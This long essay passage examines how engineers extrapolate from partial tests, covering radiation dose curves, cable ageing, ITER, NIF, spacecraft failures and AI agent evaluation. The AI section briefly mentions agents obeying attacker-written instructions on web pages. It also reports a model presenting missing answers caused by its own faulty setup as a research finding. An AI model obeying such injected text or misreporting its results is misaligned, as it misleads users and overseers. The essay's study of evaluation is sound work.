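The doubling dose used as the starting point is also open to question, because it compares the mutations that radiation causes with those that happen anyway and so depends on an accurate count of both. Selby, who worked for about 26 years with William and Liane Russell on their large mouse experiments, reports finding in 1994 that they had left out many spontaneous mutations in males. If the spontaneous rate were twice what scientists had assumed, the doubling dose would be 60 roentgens instead of 30, and even the linear curve would give an increase of only a quarter of a per cent.

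The shape of the curve is still disputed. *Using a Thought Experiment to Clarify a Radiobiological Controversy* (Shrader-Frechette, 2001) outlines three major positions. Sacks, Meyerson and Siegel (2016) reject the linear assumption as having no empirical foundation, and in May 2025 a US executive order directed the NRC to reconsider its reliance on that assumption. The critics have a point, since no direct experiment has confirmed a straight line down to the lowest doses. But a threshold is also hard to confirm, because an experiment too small to detect a rise of half a per cent is too small to rule one out.

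### Ageing a cable in an oven

Cable insulation in a power station may have to last 40 years. Engineers age it faster by heating it, because the chemical reactions that make it brittle speed up with temperature. The Arrhenius equation gives the rate of a reaction:

rate = A e^(−E/kT)

T is the absolute temperature, k is Boltzmann's constant (0.0000862 electronvolts per degree), A is a constant for the reaction, and E is its activation energy, roughly the energy that molecules need before they can react. Dividing the rate in the oven by the rate in service gives the acceleration:

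acceleration = e^[(E/k)(1/T_service − 1/T_oven)]

Suppose E is 1 electronvolt, the cable will run at 50°C (323 K), and the oven is at 120°C (393 K). The reaction then goes about 600 times faster in the oven, so 24 days of heating represent 40 years of service.

The result is very sensitive to E. If the true value were 0.9 electronvolts, the same 24 days would represent only 21 years. Engineers can measure E by testing at several temperatures, but they have to assume that the same reaction controls the cable's life at 50°C.

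A second reaction can make the prediction wrong. Suppose the first one ruins the insulation after 30 days in the oven, which implies a life of 49 years in service. Another reaction, with an activation energy of 0.5 electronvolts, would take 300 days to do the same damage in the oven, so the cable fails before anyone can see its effect. But this reaction slows by a factor of only about 24 when the temperature drops to 50°C, so it ruins the cable in service after about 20 years.

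Tests at lower temperatures would eventually reveal the change of reaction. A graph of the logarithm of lifetime against 1/T is a straight line if a single reaction causes the ageing, and it bends where another reaction takes over. In this example the bend is at about 67°C, where the cable would take eight years to fail. Tests at 90, 105 and 120°C would give a straight line and a wrong prediction for temperatures below the bend. Plant owners can guard against this by leaving spare lengths of cable in hot parts of the plant and testing one every few years.

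### How long ITER will hold its heat

A *tokamak* is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma, a very hot gas of charged particles, in which heavy hydrogen nuclei can fuse and release energy. ITER, a tokamak under construction in southern France, will be much larger than any earlier one. Its success depends heavily on the *energy confinement time*, which is the heat stored in the plasma divided by the heating power needed to maintain it.

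Turbulence carries most of the heat out, and it is so complicated that physicists have relied mainly on power laws fitted to data from many machines. Verdoolaege and Hall (2023), in *H-Mode Confinement in Tokamaks with Fully Metallic Walls*, give the formula that physicists adopted for ITER in 1998:

τ = 0.0562 I^0.93 B^0.15 n^0.41 P^−0.69 R^1.97 κ^0.78 ε^0.58 M^0.19

The confinement time τ is in seconds. I is the plasma current in millions of amperes, B the magnetic field in tesla, n the density in units of 10^19 particles per cubic metre, and P the power the plasma loses, in megawatts. R is the radius of the ring in metres, κ describes how tall the plasma's cross-section is for its width, ε is the plasma's own radius divided by R, and M is the average mass of the nuclei in atomic mass units.

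The formula gives about 3.6 seconds for ITER. The largest machines in the database, JET in England and JT-60U in Japan, had ring radii of at most a little over 3 metres, while ITER's is 6.2 metres. The prediction extends the trend to roughly twice the radius and several times the usual current. *Advanced scenarios for ITER operation* gives a 95% interval of plus or minus 28%.

A formula like this can miss a change of regime. *Scalings for Tokamak Energy Confinement*, published in 1990, gave a power law for plasmas in the ordinary low-confinement mode. But with enough heating, a plasma can suddenly switch to a high-confinement mode. In that mode, two large tokamaks held their heat 2.1 and 2.3 times as long as the power law predicted. ITER's design relies on this mode. According to *Physicists Finally Solve a 40-Year-Old Mystery About Fusion Plasma* (Lee, 2026), physicists identified the switch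 in 1982 but could not reliably calculate how much heating it takes until a Swiss group published a model in 2026.

The 1998 formula also came mostly from machines with carbon walls, whereas ITER's walls will be metal. *Assessment of the baseline scenario at q95~ 3 for ITER* found that plasmas in metal-walled machines often reached only 80 to 90% of the predicted confinement at low heating power, and that only the best of them met ITER's requirements. *The updated ITPA global H-mode confinement database* (Verdoolaege, Kaye and colleagues, 2021) added many metal-wall results and refitted the power law. *Confinement scaling with machine size* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) then sorted the data into plasmas that preserve the strong effect of size on confinement and those that weaken it.

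| Data used | Exponent of R | Prediction for ITER |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 database | 1.97 | 3.6 seconds |
| 2020 database, standard set | 1.71 | 3.07 ± 0.46 |
| 2020 database, plasmas most like ITER's | 1.19 | 2.90 ± 0.46 |
| 2020 database, plasmas that preserve the size effect | 1.7 | 3.8 |
| 2020 database, plasmas that weaken it | 0.56 | 1.9 |

Doubling the radius multiplies the confinement time by 3.9 if the radius exponent is 1.97, but by only 2.3 if it is 1.19. The predictions for ITER differ much less than this because the fit with the lower exponent gives more weight to the current. Large machines usually have large currents, so it is hard to separate the two effects using the data. Verdoolaege and Hall found that allowing for correlations like this one makes the error bars about ten times larger.

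The fall in confinement time from 3.6 seconds to about 3 is within the original error band, but it would leave ITER well short of its goal of producing 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating. Extra heating shortens the confinement time, so a plasma that holds its heat 15% less well needs about 70% more power to stay as hot. By a rough calculation from the 1998 formula, operators would have to add about 60 megawatts to the 50, and ITER would produce between four and five times its heating power instead of the planned ten.

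Hall and colleagues are more optimistic. Their classifier gives an 84% probability that ITER belongs to the group with the strong size effect, which would bring the prediction back to 3.8 seconds. This is fairly weak support, because the classifier was right only about three-quarters of the time, and the group agrees with the 1998 formula partly because they selected it to do so. *Full-radius integrated modelling of the H-mode confinement dependence on plasma size* provides better evidence. It calculates confinement from a physical model and also finds a size effect close to that of the 1998 formula. The model has matched results from three tokamaks, but all are much smaller than ITER.

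More flexible formulas do not solve the problem. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Power-law-anchored residual learning for H-mode energy confinement time in tokamaks*, trained neural networks on the same database. The network that best predicted plasmas within its training range became badly unstable outside it. It did better when it only corrected a fitted power law, but Wang and colleagues accept that no such method can make up for missing machines or missing physics. They cite ST40, a small tokamak where confinement improved steeply with the magnetic field up to 0.8 tesla and then hardly at all.

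ITER itself will settle the question, but its full fusion experiments will not begin until 2039 under the schedule announced in 2024. 罗 (2026) reports in *全球最大“人造太阳”建造又有新进展*, for the news agency Xinhua, that workers installed the seventh of the nine sections of ITER's core in November 2026 and expect to install the last two by the second quarter of 2027. SPARC, a smaller private tokamak in Massachusetts, should run earlier, but it will test the formula at a stronger magnetic field rather than a larger size.

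### The National Ignition Facility

The National Ignition Facility (NIF) at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California fuses heavy hydrogen by compressing it. Its 192 laser beams enter a small metal can and heat the walls, which give off X-rays. The X-rays blast away the outside of a capsule about two millimetres wide, and the recoil drives the rest of the capsule inwards onto the fuel. If the fuel becomes hot and dense enough, helium nuclei from the first reactions heat the remaining fuel and ignite it.

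The physicist John Nuckolls first predicted in the 1960s that about 1,000 joules of laser light would be enough for ignition, Livermore's director recalled in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Science Fair Series* (2026). By the mid-2000s, codes predicted ignition with a million joules. But in 2010 GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* reported that independent experts thought ignition unlikely at the first attempt, which the laboratory had scheduled for that year.

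The National Ignition Campaign ended in September 2012 without ignition. *External Review of the National Ignition Campaign* (Crandall, 2012) reports that the codes had predicted that the capsules would ignite or at least heat themselves substantially. The laser worked very well, but the pressure in the fuel reached only a third to a half of what ignition required. Modellers had to adjust the strength of the X-rays by up to 60% to match the measurements, and they had no physical explanation for the adjustment. The reviewers concluded that the codes were of limited use even for choosing the next experiments.

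Two shots show how abruptly a trend could break. The first, in March 2012, compressed the fuel more than any shot before it. Two weeks later the team raised the laser's power by 16% to get a faster implosion and more fusion, but the number of neutrons fell by about 70%. Clark, Weber and colleagues (2016) report in *Three-dimensional simulations of low foot and high foot implosion experiments* that at least half a microgram of capsule material had mixed into the hot centre of the fuel.

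In simulations by Clark and colleagues, most of the loss in these early shots came from ripples that grew on the capsule's surface. The worst started at the tent, a plastic film 110 nanometres thick that held the capsule in place. Even in simulations that took a month on 6,000 processors, the team could only approximate the tent, and they adjusted the X-rays to fit measurements. The simulations therefore help explain the failure but do not show that anyone could have predicted it.

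The team made progress by strengthening the early part of the laser pulse, which made the implosion more stable. The fuel reached only about half the compression but produced up to ten times as many neutrons. Edwards (2014) reported that these lower-compression implosions also came closer to the simulations. Even so, a 2016 government report questioned whether NIF could ever achieve ignition in its existing form, according to the American Institute of Physics.

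By August 2021 the team was using diamond capsules, and one shot produced 1.37 megajoules from 1.9 megajoules of laser light. Attempts to repeat it produced less energy, partly because the capsules had more flaws. *Design of first fusion experiment to achieve target gain >1* describes the next changes, which were about 8% more laser energy and a thicker capsule that could better tolerate imperfections. *Achievement of Target Gain Larger than Unity in an Inertial Fusion Experiment* (Abu-Shawareb and colleagues, 2024) reports that on 5 December 2022 the laser delivered 2.05 megajoules and the fuel released 3.1.

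Ignition is now repeatable, but its energy yield is still hard to predict. In 2025 one design produced 5 megajoules and then, on a second try, a record 8.6. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) attributes the difference to a better target and better laser delivery. The simulation codes still need correction factors, and they predict peak fusion 400 to 700 trillionths of a second too early, according to *Resolving discrepancies in bang-time predictions for indirect-drive ICF experiments on the NIF* (2025).

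The laboratory is again predicting performance beyond what it has tested. Damage to the optics has temporarily limited the laser to 1.9 megajoules, but Brunton (2026), in *National Ignition Facility Update*, expects an upgrade to 2.6 megajoules to begin operating in 2032 and to yield more than 30 megajoules. That would be over three times the record yield, with about a quarter more laser energy than the record shot used.

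### Theory, intermediate steps and the cost of trying

NIF's designers had by far the most detailed physical theory of any of these cases, yet their prediction failed badly. Their codes started from well-established laws, but the result depended on flaws too small for the codes to represent, which the implosion magnified. The theory behind oven ageing is much simpler and works well as long as one reaction dominates. Engineers are therefore justified in extrapolating from a law only if they also know which other effects might become important.

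Intermediate steps can reveal such effects. Tokamak builders have increased the size of their machines in many steps, and ITER is about twice as large as the biggest machines in its database. Livermore's previous large laser, Nova, delivered only a few per cent of NIF's energy, so the NIF team met many of its problems for the first time at full scale. Intermediate steps help less with low doses of radiation, because lower doses have smaller effects, which take larger experiments to detect. Weinberg estimated that an experiment would need 10 million mice even at 5 rems, roughly what a woman might receive over her childbearing years at the permitted rate. Researchers would still have to extrapolate the result from mice to people.

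Only repeated trials corrected the NIF prediction. The team could keep running them because a failed shot destroyed little more than the target, and they could change the capsule or laser pulse for the next shot. ITER's operators will be able to adjust its current, density and heating, but not its radius. At Vajont, the wave prediction was not tested at full scale until the disaster.

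## Spacecraft launched without a complete test

A planetary lander gets one attempt, so its engineers can't do as the NIF team did and correct a bad prediction through repeated trials. They also can't rehearse the whole flight on Earth, so before launch they test the parts, run the software against simulated flights and use analysis to connect the results. When a mission fails, an inquiry often publishes what they tested and what they didn't.

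### Ariane 5's first flight

Europe's Ariane 5 rocket broke up on its first flight, on 4 June 1996. The inquiry board's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), traces the loss to two identical guidance units, which measured how the rocket was moving. Ariane 4 already used nearly the same units and software.

The software included a routine that aligned the unit before launch. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that crews could restart an interrupted countdown without a 45-minute realignment. They had used this feature once, in 1989. The feature served no purpose on Ariane 5, but the developers kept it so that the two rockets would run the same software.

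The routine converted a number related to horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4, and the number passed that limit about 30 seconds after lift-off. Seven conversions carried this risk, but the developers had protected only four to save computing time, reasoning that the other three values would stay small enough. The specification required a unit to shut down after any such error, which made sense for random hardware faults because a backup could take over. But this was a common-cause failure, since the backup ran the same software and the same error had shut it down a twentieth of a second earlier. The main computer then treated the active unit's error message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits.

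No test bench could reproduce Ariane 5's acceleration, but engineers could have fed artificial acceleration signals into a real inertial reference unit and run its software through a simulated flight. They had planned to do this in their simulations of the whole control system, but in 1992 they decided to use software models of the units instead. They argued that the units had already passed their own tests, that the artificial signals would be too imprecise to check navigation, and that only a model could simulate the units' failures.

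Lions accepts these arguments as technically valid but thinks the decision was risky, because the simulation was also meant to check that the parts worked together. The units were tested separately, but not on Ariane 5's trajectory, because the partners had agreed to leave it out of the specification. After the accident, a simulation with the unit's software and the real trajectory reproduced the failure.

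### Mars Polar Lander's false landing signal

NASA's Mars Polar Lander stopped transmitting, as planned, before it entered the Martian atmosphere on 3 December 1999, and nobody heard from it again. Each of its three legs had a sensor to detect touchdown so that the software could shut down the engines. The legs unfolded at a height of about 1,500 metres, and the jolt could produce a false signal lasting 5 to 33 milliseconds. The software checked each sensor every 10 milliseconds and accepted two positive readings in a row as a landing. A false signal of 20 milliseconds or more would always pass this check.

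The Mars Polar Lander's software ignored the sensors until the lander was 40 metres up, but it didn't erase a landing it had already recorded. It would therefore have shut down the engines at 40 metres, and the lander would have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second instead of 2.4. JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), from the laboratory that managed the mission, calls this the most probable cause of the loss. Nobody can confirm it, because the project had saved money by sending no data during the landing. The report also lists six other plausible causes.

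The engineers had several chances to find the fault:

- A leg test in June 1997 produced the false signal. Two weeks later, programmers reviewed the landing code without considering it.
- The system requirements said not to use the sensors until the lander was near the ground. The software specification left this sentence out, so nobody tested for it.
- In June 1998 technicians unfolded the legs on the complete spacecraft with the landing software running. Because of an error in a drawing, they had wired the sensors wrongly, so no signal got through. They corrected the wiring and pushed up on the feet, and the software detected a landing. But they didn't unfold the legs again.

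Repeating that last test was clearly feasible and might have revealed the fault. After the loss, an engineer found the fault by accident during a simulated landing of a similar lander. He pressed the touchdown button too early and let go, but the engines still shut down prematurely. One extra line of code was enough to correct the error.

The investigators give no specific reason why the technicians didn't repeat the leg test, but the project was short of money and people. NASA's *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team Summary Report* (2000) estimates that the project was underfunded by at least 30%. The lander and a companion orbiter together cost about $190 million, slightly less than the single Pathfinder lander that reached Mars in 1997. Much of the development staff worked 60 hours a week for long periods.

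Two small probes called Deep Space 2 travelled with the lander and were meant to hit the surface at about 200 metres per second. Managers had cancelled a planned impact test of a complete, powered probe because of the schedule and because they wanted the test probe for other work. Both probes were lost, and investigators couldn't find a probable cause, so nobody knows whether the test would have saved them.

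### Starliner's mission in segments

Boeing launched its uncrewed Starliner capsule towards the International Space Station on 20 December 2019. The capsule set its clock from the rocket's computer too early, before the final countdown had fixed the launch time. The clock was hours off, so the software skipped the engine burn needed to reach orbit. Controllers started the burn by remote command, but the capsule used too much fuel to continue to the station.

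Spaceflight Now's *Boeing says thorough testing would have caught Starliner software problems* reports that Boeing and the rocket's maker simulated the launch together, but ended the simulation when the capsule separated from the rocket. The burn was due about half an hour after lift-off, so a slightly longer run would have revealed the fault. Boeing tested the rest of the mission in segments because a single run from launch to docking would have taken more than 25 hours. According to Space War's *Boeing says longer Starliner software tests could have prevented flight failure*, Boeing's programme manager, John Mulholland, said that engineers found this more logical and that the decision was "definitely not a matter of cost". A test that starts in the middle of a mission has to assume a starting state, such as a correct clock, so it can't reveal an error carried over from an earlier segment.

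The clock error prompted engineers to check other software during the flight, and they found a second fault. Before re-entry, the capsule would drop its service module, which carried the main thrusters. The module's controller had the wrong thruster settings for flying after separation, so the module could have hit the capsule. When Boeing tested this software before the flight, the real controller was in New Mexico for engine tests, so Boeing used a simulated one, which didn't have the correct settings either. The real controller was back in the laboratory by the time of the flight, so engineers could run the missing test during the two-day mission. They found the error and sent a correction before the capsule landed on 22 December.

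NASA and Boeing's joint review made 80 recommendations. ClickOrlando's *NASA closes investigation into Boeing Starliner's botched first spaceflight* (2020) reports that 21 of them concerned testing and simulation, including a full test run before every flight with as much flight hardware as possible. Such runs are good at finding software errors, but a simulated mission in a software laboratory doesn't expose real thrusters to the heat and wear of flight. Several thrusters failed on Starliner's first crewed flight in 2024, Aerospace America reports, and NASA brought the capsule back without its crew.

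### The Huygens radio link

The European probe Huygens travelled to Saturn's moon Titan aboard NASA's Cassini spacecraft, which was to relay the probe's signals to Earth during the descent. The two would move relative to each other at about 5.6 kilometres per second, so the Doppler effect would shift every frequency in the signal by about 19 parts in a million. The designers allowed for this shift in the radio frequency, but it also changes how fast the data arrive. Cassini's receiver couldn't adjust to that change, even though it was only about one bit every seven seconds at a data rate of 8,000 bits per second.

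The receiver's design came from earlier missions with data rates of up to 2,000 bits per second. MathWorks' *A Model Recovery* says nobody adjusted one software setting for this mission's faster rate. The engineers also did not test the complete link with a realistic Doppler shift before launch. They considered a fuller test but rejected it because they would have had to take apart finished equipment and certify it again.

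They did the test in February 2000, more than two years into the flight, by sending Cassini an imitation of Huygens's signal from Earth. The receiver lost data only when the signal included the Doppler shift. Nobody could change the faulty setting in flight, and ESA's *Modest hero sparks team response* reports that smaller fixes, such as a lower data rate, were not enough. The mission still had almost five years left, so the engineers redesigned Cassini's path to pass Titan at a much greater distance, which reduced the Doppler shift.

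Huygens landed successfully in January 2005, but the mission lost about half of its pictures because someone had left out a command that one of Cassini's two receiving channels needed.

### Hubble's mirror and the James Webb telescope

NASA had learned from the Hubble Space Telescope that omitting a test can let a serious flaw reach orbit. After the telescope's launch in 1990, astronomers discovered that its 2.4-metre main mirror was too flat at the edge by about two thousandths of a millimetre. The manufacturer had polished the mirror very precisely to the wrong shape, because one lens in the optical instrument guiding the work was 1.3 millimetres out of place. Two other instruments had shown an error, but the manufacturer dismissed their results because it considered those instruments less accurate. Nobody then tested the focus of the finished telescope. Confirming its full performance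 would have been very expensive, but a much cruder test could have revealed such a large error. Astronauts installed corrective optics in 1993.

The James Webb Space Telescope, launched in 2021, is about 1.5 million kilometres from Earth, too far for a repair crew. Its 6.5-metre mirror has 18 segments and works below −220°C, behind a sunshield the size of a tennis court. No suitable vacuum chamber could hold the telescope with its sunshield open, so engineers tested the observatory in two main parts. In 2017 they put the telescope and instruments in a chamber in Houston for about 100 days, much of it at operating temperature. They tested the second part, the spacecraft and sunshield, separately, and used a one-third-scale model to measure how well the shield blocked heat.

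The engineers then had to use computer models to connect the results. To check the optics, they measured the shape of the whole mirror. They also sent light out through the telescope to flat mirrors, which reflected it back into the instruments. The flat mirrors covered only small areas of the main one, so the engineers used a model to combine these results with measurements of each segment and predict the final image. To check the cooling, they used equipment in the chamber to imitate the heat from the missing spacecraft and sunshield. They validated their thermal model against the measured temperatures before using it to predict those of the complete observatory. Because of Hubble, they also measured important optical properties in at least two independent ways.

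Motors can move each of Webb's mirror segments in space, so ground tests only had to show that the motors could correct any likely misalignment, and that the segments had no serious errors of shape that the motors couldn't fix. The tests didn't have to prove that the segments would be aligned after launch. In space, the telescope produced images as sharp as its optics theoretically allow at wavelengths down to 1.1 micrometres, well below the required 2 micrometres.

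Unfolding the observatory left less room for error, because any one of 344 possible failures could have ended the mission. Engineers therefore rehearsed the steps on the ground, using equipment that partly offset gravity. In 2017 the sunshield tore during a rehearsal. The next year, screws and washers came off the sunshield's cover in a test that simulated the noise of launch.

### The sky-crane landings

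NASA used a *sky crane* to land the rovers Curiosity (2012) and Perseverance (2021) on Mars. After a parachute had slowed each spacecraft, a rocket-powered platform took over and lowered the rover on cords about 7.5 metres long until its wheels touched the ground.

Engineers split Curiosity's landing into phases and tested the equipment for each. They tested heat shield material in jets of hot gas, the parachute in a huge wind tunnel, and the landing radar on a helicopter and a fighter jet. The hot-gas tests led them to replace the original heat shield material.

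The joins were the moments when one phase ended and the next began. Engineers simulated thousands of landings with different winds, air densities and equipment errors to check that each phase would end at a height, speed and angle that the next could handle. They also tested one interaction directly by hanging a mock rover below the helicopter that carried the radar, to see whether the rover would disturb the readings.

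The sky crane avoided Mars Polar Lander's weakness by detecting touchdown from the engines' thrust. Once the ground supported the rover, the platform needed much less thrust to keep descending at the same speed. The software cut the cords only after the thrust had stayed low for about a second, so a brief jolt could not trigger the cut.

Engineers tested Perseverance's parachute more severely. In 2014 and 2015, larger experimental parachutes had torn at supersonic speed, which raised doubts about relying on slower tests. So they launched Perseverance's type of parachute on rockets and opened it at supersonic speed, high above the Earth. The last test put about 85% more force on it than they expected on Mars.

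Two successful landings are weak statistical evidence, because the zero-failure bound rules out only failure rates above 78% with 95% confidence. But both rovers sent data during the descent, so engineers could compare each phase with their predictions, which they could not do for Mars Polar Lander.

### Impossible tests and skipped tests

The faults in Ariane 5, Starliner and Huygens, and the probable one in Mars Polar Lander, would all have appeared in feasible tests. Engineers couldn't reproduce the acceleration of Ariane 5 or the gravity of Mars, but they could have tested the guidance unit on a bench and the lander's leg sensors in the building where technicians had already unfolded the legs.

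Engineers on two projects skipped a useful test because an ideal one was difficult. Ariane's engineers left the real guidance units out of their tests, partly because the simulation would be imprecise, and Hubble's engineers never made a crude check of the finished telescope's focus. Lions argues that Ariane's engineers should have accepted less precision to test the real equipment with the rest of the system. He allows a simulator to replace a part only after a careful check that earlier tests have covered everything the simulator leaves out. Ariane's engineers had not met this condition, and neither had Boeing when it used the simulated thruster controller.

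A complete test may be technically possible but too expensive. A full impact test of a Deep Space 2 probe in its protective shell needed a more suitable air gun than the project had. Engineers could perhaps have developed one, but it might have cost too much for a small experimental mission.

### What accident reports leave out

Agencies investigate failures in detail but seldom ask which tests a successful mission skipped, so nobody knows how many spacecraft succeeded despite similar gaps in testing. NASA's assessment team compared three successful missions with three failures and found that the failures had smaller margins and less thorough testing. But the team knew the outcomes in advance, and the missions also differed in other ways, such as their managers' experience. One of the successes, Deep Space 1, had followed good practice only partly.

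Investigators also find faults because they look for them. The Mars Polar Lander inquiry discovered another software error, unrelated to the probable cause of the crash, that could have stopped the lander from switching to a backup receiver after landing. Boeing found Starliner's second fault only because the first had prompted a search. Similar searches of successful spacecraft would probably reveal faults too, so finding several in a failed one doesn't show that its engineers were unusually careless.

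The missing test looks obvious once investigators know the fault. Mulholland made this point about Starliner, and it is a reasonable defence, because before the launch the extra half hour of simulation was only one of many tests Boeing could have added. The defence is less convincing when engineers had already seen the value of a test, as with Ariane, whose team had originally planned to include the real guidance units, and Deep Space 2, whose project had planned its impact test.

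Recognising a danger in advance isn't always enough. Shortly before Mars Polar Lander arrived, a team of more than 50 experts listed a false touchdown signal among the ways it could fail. According to JPL, they had no concerns after the contractor described the software and its testing.

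## AI systems tested in parts and in artificial settings

Spacecraft engineers knew what each part of a lander was meant to do, and many of the faults they missed arose where one part met another. AI developers also test parts and draw conclusions about the whole. They can run their complete software as often as they like, which is a great advantage. But the most important part of that software, the model, has no full specification, and its behaviour depends on who uses it, what input it receives and whether the situation looks like a test.

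### How developers build and test an AI system

The core of a current AI system is a *model*, a very large set of numbers that developers adjust, or train, until it turns input text into useful output text. To make the model do a job, a company adds written instructions, a memory, and tools for searching the web, running programs or sending messages. A control program calls the model repeatedly and gives it the result of each step. Together these parts make an *agent*. Companies often add safeguards, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with weapons. In use, the agent deals with people and sometimes other agents.

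*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels: the model, the agent, and the deployed system, which includes the operators and their organisation. *Evaluations* are tests of an AI system's abilities or conduct, and they can address any of these levels. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and it often tests a model with little added to it. Other evaluations give an agent a job in a simulated company or computer network, and a few study people using the system. A benchmark is close to a component test of a reactor, and a simulated job is close to an integral test.

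Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that good benchmark scores are necessary but not enough to establish safety, because a system can do harm even when every component meets its specification. One of their examples is an American program that chose patients for extra care, judging how ill they were by what their care had cost. Black patients spend far less on health care than others with equivalent conditions, so the program underestimated their needs. Testing how accurately it predicted costs would not have revealed this.

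### Why tests of the parts do not add up

A fault tree needs identifiable parts, each with a known function and failure rate. An AI model has no such parts. Its abilities to do arithmetic and to refuse dangerous requests both came from training, not from separate pieces designed for each task, and developers only partly understand how its parameters produce them. Kroll and colleagues point out that treating the whole model as a single component only appears to remove the problem of interactions, because a vast number of them still occur inside that component.

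The connections between AI agents have no fixed specification. In an ordinary machine, engineers write down what one part will send to another and test both parts against that document. One agent usually passes work to another in plain language that it composes at the time. A tester can give the second agent sample messages, but the first may never write anything like them.

The inputs are also unbounded. Testers of ordinary software can't try every input, so they sort inputs into classes that the program should treat alike and test one from each. Richard and colleagues use an imaginary agent that reassigns military units to show how this fails. One of its proposals moves a maintenance unit between two support areas. Another moves the unit that is screening the main force, an hour before that force is due to attack. Both proposals reassign one unit, so a tester might put them in the same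 class and try only the harmless one.

An agent with a search tool also chooses much of its own input while it works. A web page it opens may contain text that an attacker wrote to look like an instruction, and the agent may obey it. The engineers who tested Sizewell B's protection system could list the events that should shut the reactor down, but no such list exists for an agent that reads the open web.

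Memory also makes agents harder to test. An agent that keeps notes from one week to the next may act differently in the second week, even though nobody has changed the software. Engineers usually repeat their tests when the version number changes, so they may miss this change in behavior.

Richard and colleagues also imagine a planning agent that assigns supply, attack and intelligence-gathering to three separate agents. Each returns a sound plan, but the three plans assume different timetables, so the error arises only when someone combines them. Richard and colleagues worked out these weaknesses by comparing 240 published testing practices with the properties of agents, and have not checked them by experiment.

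Kroll and colleagues argue that AI is not unusually hard to assess, and they find the same mistakes in older technologies. Boeing argued to regulators that a subsystem of its 737 MAX was safe because it had worked well in a military tanker. The subsystem differed in important ways on the new aircraft, and a series of fatal accidents followed. Kroll and colleagues are right that the problem of interactions is old. But Boeing's engineers could compare the designs of both aircraft, while no document records how a model will respond to a new kind of request.

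### One hundred steps at 99%

Suppose an agent completes each step of a job correctly 99% of the time, and the job takes 100 steps. If errors are independent and the agent never corrects one, the steps are like parts in series, and the chance of finishing without an error is

0.99^100 = 0.37.

An agent that looks excellent in tests of single steps would therefore fail almost two jobs in three. To finish 90% of them, it would need to get each step right about 99.9% of the time.

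Neither condition holds for real agents. They often correct their own mistakes, for example when a program they wrote stops with an error message. If the agent in the example repaired nine in ten of its mistakes, only one step in 1,000 would leave a lasting error, and the agent would finish 90% of its jobs.

Errors also cluster, because some jobs are harder than others. Suppose the agent makes no mistakes on nine jobs in ten and gets each step wrong 10% of the time on the tenth. It still gets 99% of steps right on average, but it again finishes about 90% of its jobs.

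Dependence between steps can also make the result worse. A test of a single step usually begins from a correct state, as Boeing's tests of separate segments of Starliner's flight did. In a real job, the fiftieth step begins from whatever the first 49 left behind, which may include misleading notes and half-finished files. If success per step fell steadily from 99% at the start of a 100-step job to 97% at the end, the agent would finish 13% of such jobs.

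Even in these simple examples, the same 99% is compatible with anything from 13% to 90%, so testers have to run an agent on long jobs to find out how well it does them.

### Benchmarks and real work

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on 240 freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to complete. Judges compare the agent's work with the professional's, and the score is the share of projects where the agent's work is at least as good. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8% for a later model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

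The first result was a useful corrective to benchmarks on which models were already matching or beating people, but thirteen months later it was off by a factor of more than sixteen. Although tests of whole jobs are more realistic than benchmarks, their results go out of date just as fast.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles. The October 2026 round tested six models on 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch's staff graded the results against the requirements they would apply to a colleague's work. Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

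That is still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of that work. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other models. It set the models' output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models. The planning, programming and analysis might each have earned marks if tested separately, but together they produced a false conclusion.

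An average over requirements also doesn't show how rarely a piece of work meets all of them. If a task had ten independent requirements and a model met each 82% of the time, it would meet all ten in only 14% of attempts.

Epoch also compares models on an index that combines their scores on many benchmarks. In November the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, were roughly level on that index, so an employer using it to choose between them would have had no reason to prefer either. However, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that on Epoch's own work, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher.

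Benchmarks may miss such differences because designers favour tasks that are easy to grade and developers sometimes train models for the benchmark. The models did better on Epoch's clearly defined tasks than on those that needed judgement.

None of the six models met Epoch's standard on any task in November, although one of them had matched professionals on 41% of the freelance projects. These results don't conflict, because the two tests used different kinds of work and different standards. Epoch had also removed a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it. If testers remove each task once models master it, the remaining tasks will always show models failing. Even a test of whole jobs covers only a sample of jobs that someone has chosen.

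### Adding a beginner

A system's performance also depends on the person using it. In the spring of 2025, benchmarks suggested that AI models could give expert help with laboratory biology. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult practical questions, OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to suit their specialities. Many people worried that such a model could help a beginner make a dangerous virus.

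*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help novices with biology in a real laboratory. The study ran from June to August 2025 and randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. Both could search the internet, but only one could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including o3, without the usual safety filters. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work through five tasks that together imitated the steps of building a virus. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

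Three of the tasks formed the core of the process. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The investigators had expected about 40% with AI and 19% without it.

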